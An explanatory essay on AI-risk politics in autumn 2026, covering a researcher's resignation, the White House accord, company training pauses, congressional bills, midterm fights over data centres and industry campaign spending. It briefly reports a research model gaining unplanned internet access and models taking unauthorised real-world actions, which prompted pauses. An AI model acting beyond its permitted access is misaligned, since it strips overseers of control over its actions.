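On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time senior people still at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

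Hubinger's post had 40 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and present or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their own warnings. Many of those views must have come from the same people. Even so, the post and the warnings that followed came closer than anything before them to the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never ring. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) quotes security experts who thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight but not for panic.

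President Donald Trump first responded on September 14 by calling the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax and comparing it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also said that he was enough of a guardrail himself, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports.

Fifteen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that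 needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). In two months he had gone from denying the problem to accepting it and preferring voluntary measures. Much of the opposition to climate policy took decades to make the same change.

The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

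OpenAI also took steps of its own. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

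On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay's length. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped.

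Congress has passed no law to prevent AI catastrophes. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

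### Data centres and the midterms

According to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. AI certainly affected the campaign and probably affected some results, but mainly through data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents blamed the data centres for higher electricity bills and strained water supplies.

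Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts Democratic-aligned spending on advertisements against data centres at $140 million. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won a Senate seat with advertisements that called the Republican incumbent "Data Center Darline". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had also taken a hard line on data centres. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats.

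The number of votes this moved is harder to show. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records favourable to AI. But Republicans in Congress generally leaned towards supporting data centres, so that share needs to be compared with the share of supporters among Republicans who won similar seats. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, voters could give that answer about as many issues as they liked, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more of them cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran.

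CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed having a data centre built in their area, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue mattered to these voters, but not enough to make them switch parties.

Local votes held directly on data centres showed public opinion more clearly. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, counts 41 local measures in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. People tend to organise such votes where opposition is already strong, so the results overstate national opposition. But in a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans also opposed having an AI data centre in their own community.

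None of this required anyone to fear a machine takeover. Limits on data centres could still slow the development of the most capable systems by making computing power scarcer, but a company that one county turns away can often build in another.

### What the public changed

Politicians and companies rarely explain why they act, and several kinds of pressure arrived at once, so the table gives the most likely trigger for each step.

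| Step | Most likely trigger | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September | A model's unplanned internet access | None |
| OpenAI's shelved model | Poor results in the company's own tests | None |
| White House accord | Unclear; staff warnings and the coming election are both possible | None |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The company's own safety concerns; no incident, according to Amodei | None |
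| Three proposals in Congress | Unclear; public concern is a likely influence | None unless passed |
| Local votes on data centres | Voters themselves | Varies by place |

The accord is the national step that public pressure most plausibly caused. It came three weeks after Coxon's resignation and five weeks before an election, and it reversed what the president had said two weeks earlier. But Trump's advisers had heard the same warnings as voters, and the companies had their own reasons to prefer voluntary commitments to a law. The election result came too late to have caused the accord, though it may have made the administration keener to set firm dates in December.

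Employees probably had more influence on the companies than voters did. In July more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training over the summer, partly in response to this growing concern, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions in the real world. Staff have power that voters lack because a company that loses its best researchers falls behind. But their influence had limits, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

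Public opinion can also have an effect before any law is passed, when a company adopts precautions to avoid a stricter law. Outsiders can't easily observe this motive, but it may explain some of the steps in the table. A company acting for that reason needs to do only enough to prevent the law, which may be much less than safety requires.

### Campaign money, lobbying and China

The AI industry set out to keep politicians from regulating it heavily. It works mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts the network at $140 million. According to Gage, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million together.

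The AI company Anthropic, however, gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. Gage reports that by November 6, groups on the side of regulation had spent $44.4 million on the elections and the industry's side had spent $27.9 million. Such funding is unusual from an industry threatened with regulation, since oil companies did not pay for campaigns to tax carbon on anything like that scale. Part of the "public" pressure for AI safety therefore comes from an AI company, which might gain if rules burden its rivals more.

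The industry got little for its money. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it chose. Every candidate targeted by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups that attack the industry's allies, lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

The results for groups that backed candidates in both parties support that warning. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, won the seat that Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First, was seeking. Party mattered more than AI there, and probably in most other places.

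The industry's tactics are better evidence that its cause is unpopular. Researchers collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs and found that most did not discuss AI, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) suggests that the money may even have made AI a more prominent issue by giving candidates something to campaign against. Fortune (2026) found that by June, after 35 elections, AI companies were getting very little for the millions they had spent.

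One bad year is unlikely to end the AI industry's political spending. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that groups focused on safety were still far behind the industry in fundraising in July. Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and plans for 2028. Lobbying between elections may matter more, because few voters watch officials write the details of a rule. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one.

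Companies can also appeal to rivalry with China. Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to WYSU (2026). This argument has some force against a long pause, but less against audits and accident reports, which take a company little time. In November Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). If the two governments agree on limits, companies will lose their best argument against such limits.

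Investors add to the pressure for speed. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was planning to do so at more than $1 trillion. A long pause would be expensive for a company that has to justify such a valuation.

### Two clocks

Whether public pressure succeeds in time depends on a race between two uncertain dates: the arrival of dangerous machines and the start of a law that restrains them. Suppose the machines have a constant chance h of arriving in each year, and the law takes L years. The chance that the machines come first is

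1 − (1 − h)ᴸ.

If h is 7 per cent, an illustrative figure, and the law takes 13 years, as the ozone treaty did, this comes to 1 − 0.93¹³, or about 61 per cent. If the law takes two years, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did, the chance is about 14 per cent. Other assumptions give these results:

| Yearly chance of arrival | Law takes 2 years | 5 years | 13 years | 26 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
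| 3% | 6% | 14% | 33% | 55% |
| 7% | 14% | 30% | 61% | 85% |
| 15% | 28% | 56% | 88% | 99% |

Ord's forecast, with a median date of 2038, implies about 5.6 per cent a year, somewhat less than the 7 per cent. Using the lower rate would reduce the 61 per cent to 53 and the 14 per cent to 11.

Historical lags are measured from the first credible warning, so part of the lag for AI has already passed. Many people would date that warning to May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. A lag of 13 years would then end in 2036, and the chance that the machines arrive within the remaining ten years is 52 per cent. If the first credible warning was instead Good's 1965 paper, the lag is already longer than any in the six historical cases.

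Nobody knows how long a law will take, and this uncertainty slightly improves the odds that it comes in time. If a law is equally likely to take two years or 24, the average is still 13 years, but the chance that the machines come first falls from 61 to 48 per cent. A quick law would help more than a very slow one would hurt, because after 13 years the machines will probably have arrived anyway.

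American politics allows a more specific estimate. The Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto on their own. If Trump keeps opposing robust regulation until he leaves office in January 2029, and a new president then signs a law that takes 18 months to take effect, its main measures would begin about three and a half years from now. At 7 per cent a year, the chance that the machines arrive before then is about 23 per cent. States could act sooner. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, but Leading the Future wants a single federal law that would override them.

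The same arithmetic helps to compare ways of gaining time. If a law is 13 years away, passing it a year sooner lowers the chance of being too late by about three percentage points. Anthropic's six-week delay, which is supposed to postpone the machines by two or three days, lowers it by about 0.02 points. The delay may be worth more if the company uses the six weeks to solve a safety problem, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

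It also leaves out the possibility that people may avoid catastrophe by keeping control of dangerous machines without a law, and that a law that comes first may be weak or badly enforced, like Britain's asbestos rules of 1931. The two clocks also affect each other. Rapid progress brings the machines sooner, but it also causes more incidents and alarm, which could bring the law forward. That effect will come too late if most of the frightening incidents happen only shortly before the machines become uncontrollable.

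### Whether the pressure is enough

On November 5 Michael Kleinman responded to the Senate results by claiming victory in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). Kleinman runs US policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Optimists can point out that a president who called the danger a hoax accepted a safety agreement two weeks later, and that the industry's candidates lost. Voters also moved from vague worry to binding decisions about data centres within one election season. On this view the voluntary steps are a beginning, as the early switch away from CFC spray cans was.

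The opposite view is that the public has won promises rather than limits. Every national step so far depends on companies keeping their word, and a company can end a pause whenever it likes. Forecasters have estimated the effect of only one delay, and they expect it to gain a few days. Voters who dislike data centres may also be satisfied with lower electricity bills, and then the pressure would fade while the most capable systems kept improving.

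For now, the second view fits the record on loss of control better. The comparison with CFCs is too optimistic about AI companies, because the makers of spray cans could switch to a cheaper product, while nobody has a cheap substitute for a more capable model. But the optimists are right that the politics changed much faster in the autumn of 2026 than the June poll would have led people to expect. The drug law of 1962 also shows how quickly a bill that is already prepared can pass once enough people are frightened.

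The audits will be an early test of voluntary commitments. If an auditor finds a serious fault in one of the six companies and the company stops work until it has fixed it, voluntary commitments will have achieved something that would otherwise require a law. If the findings stay secret, or the company carries on regardless, Congress will have a much better argument for making the audits compulsory.
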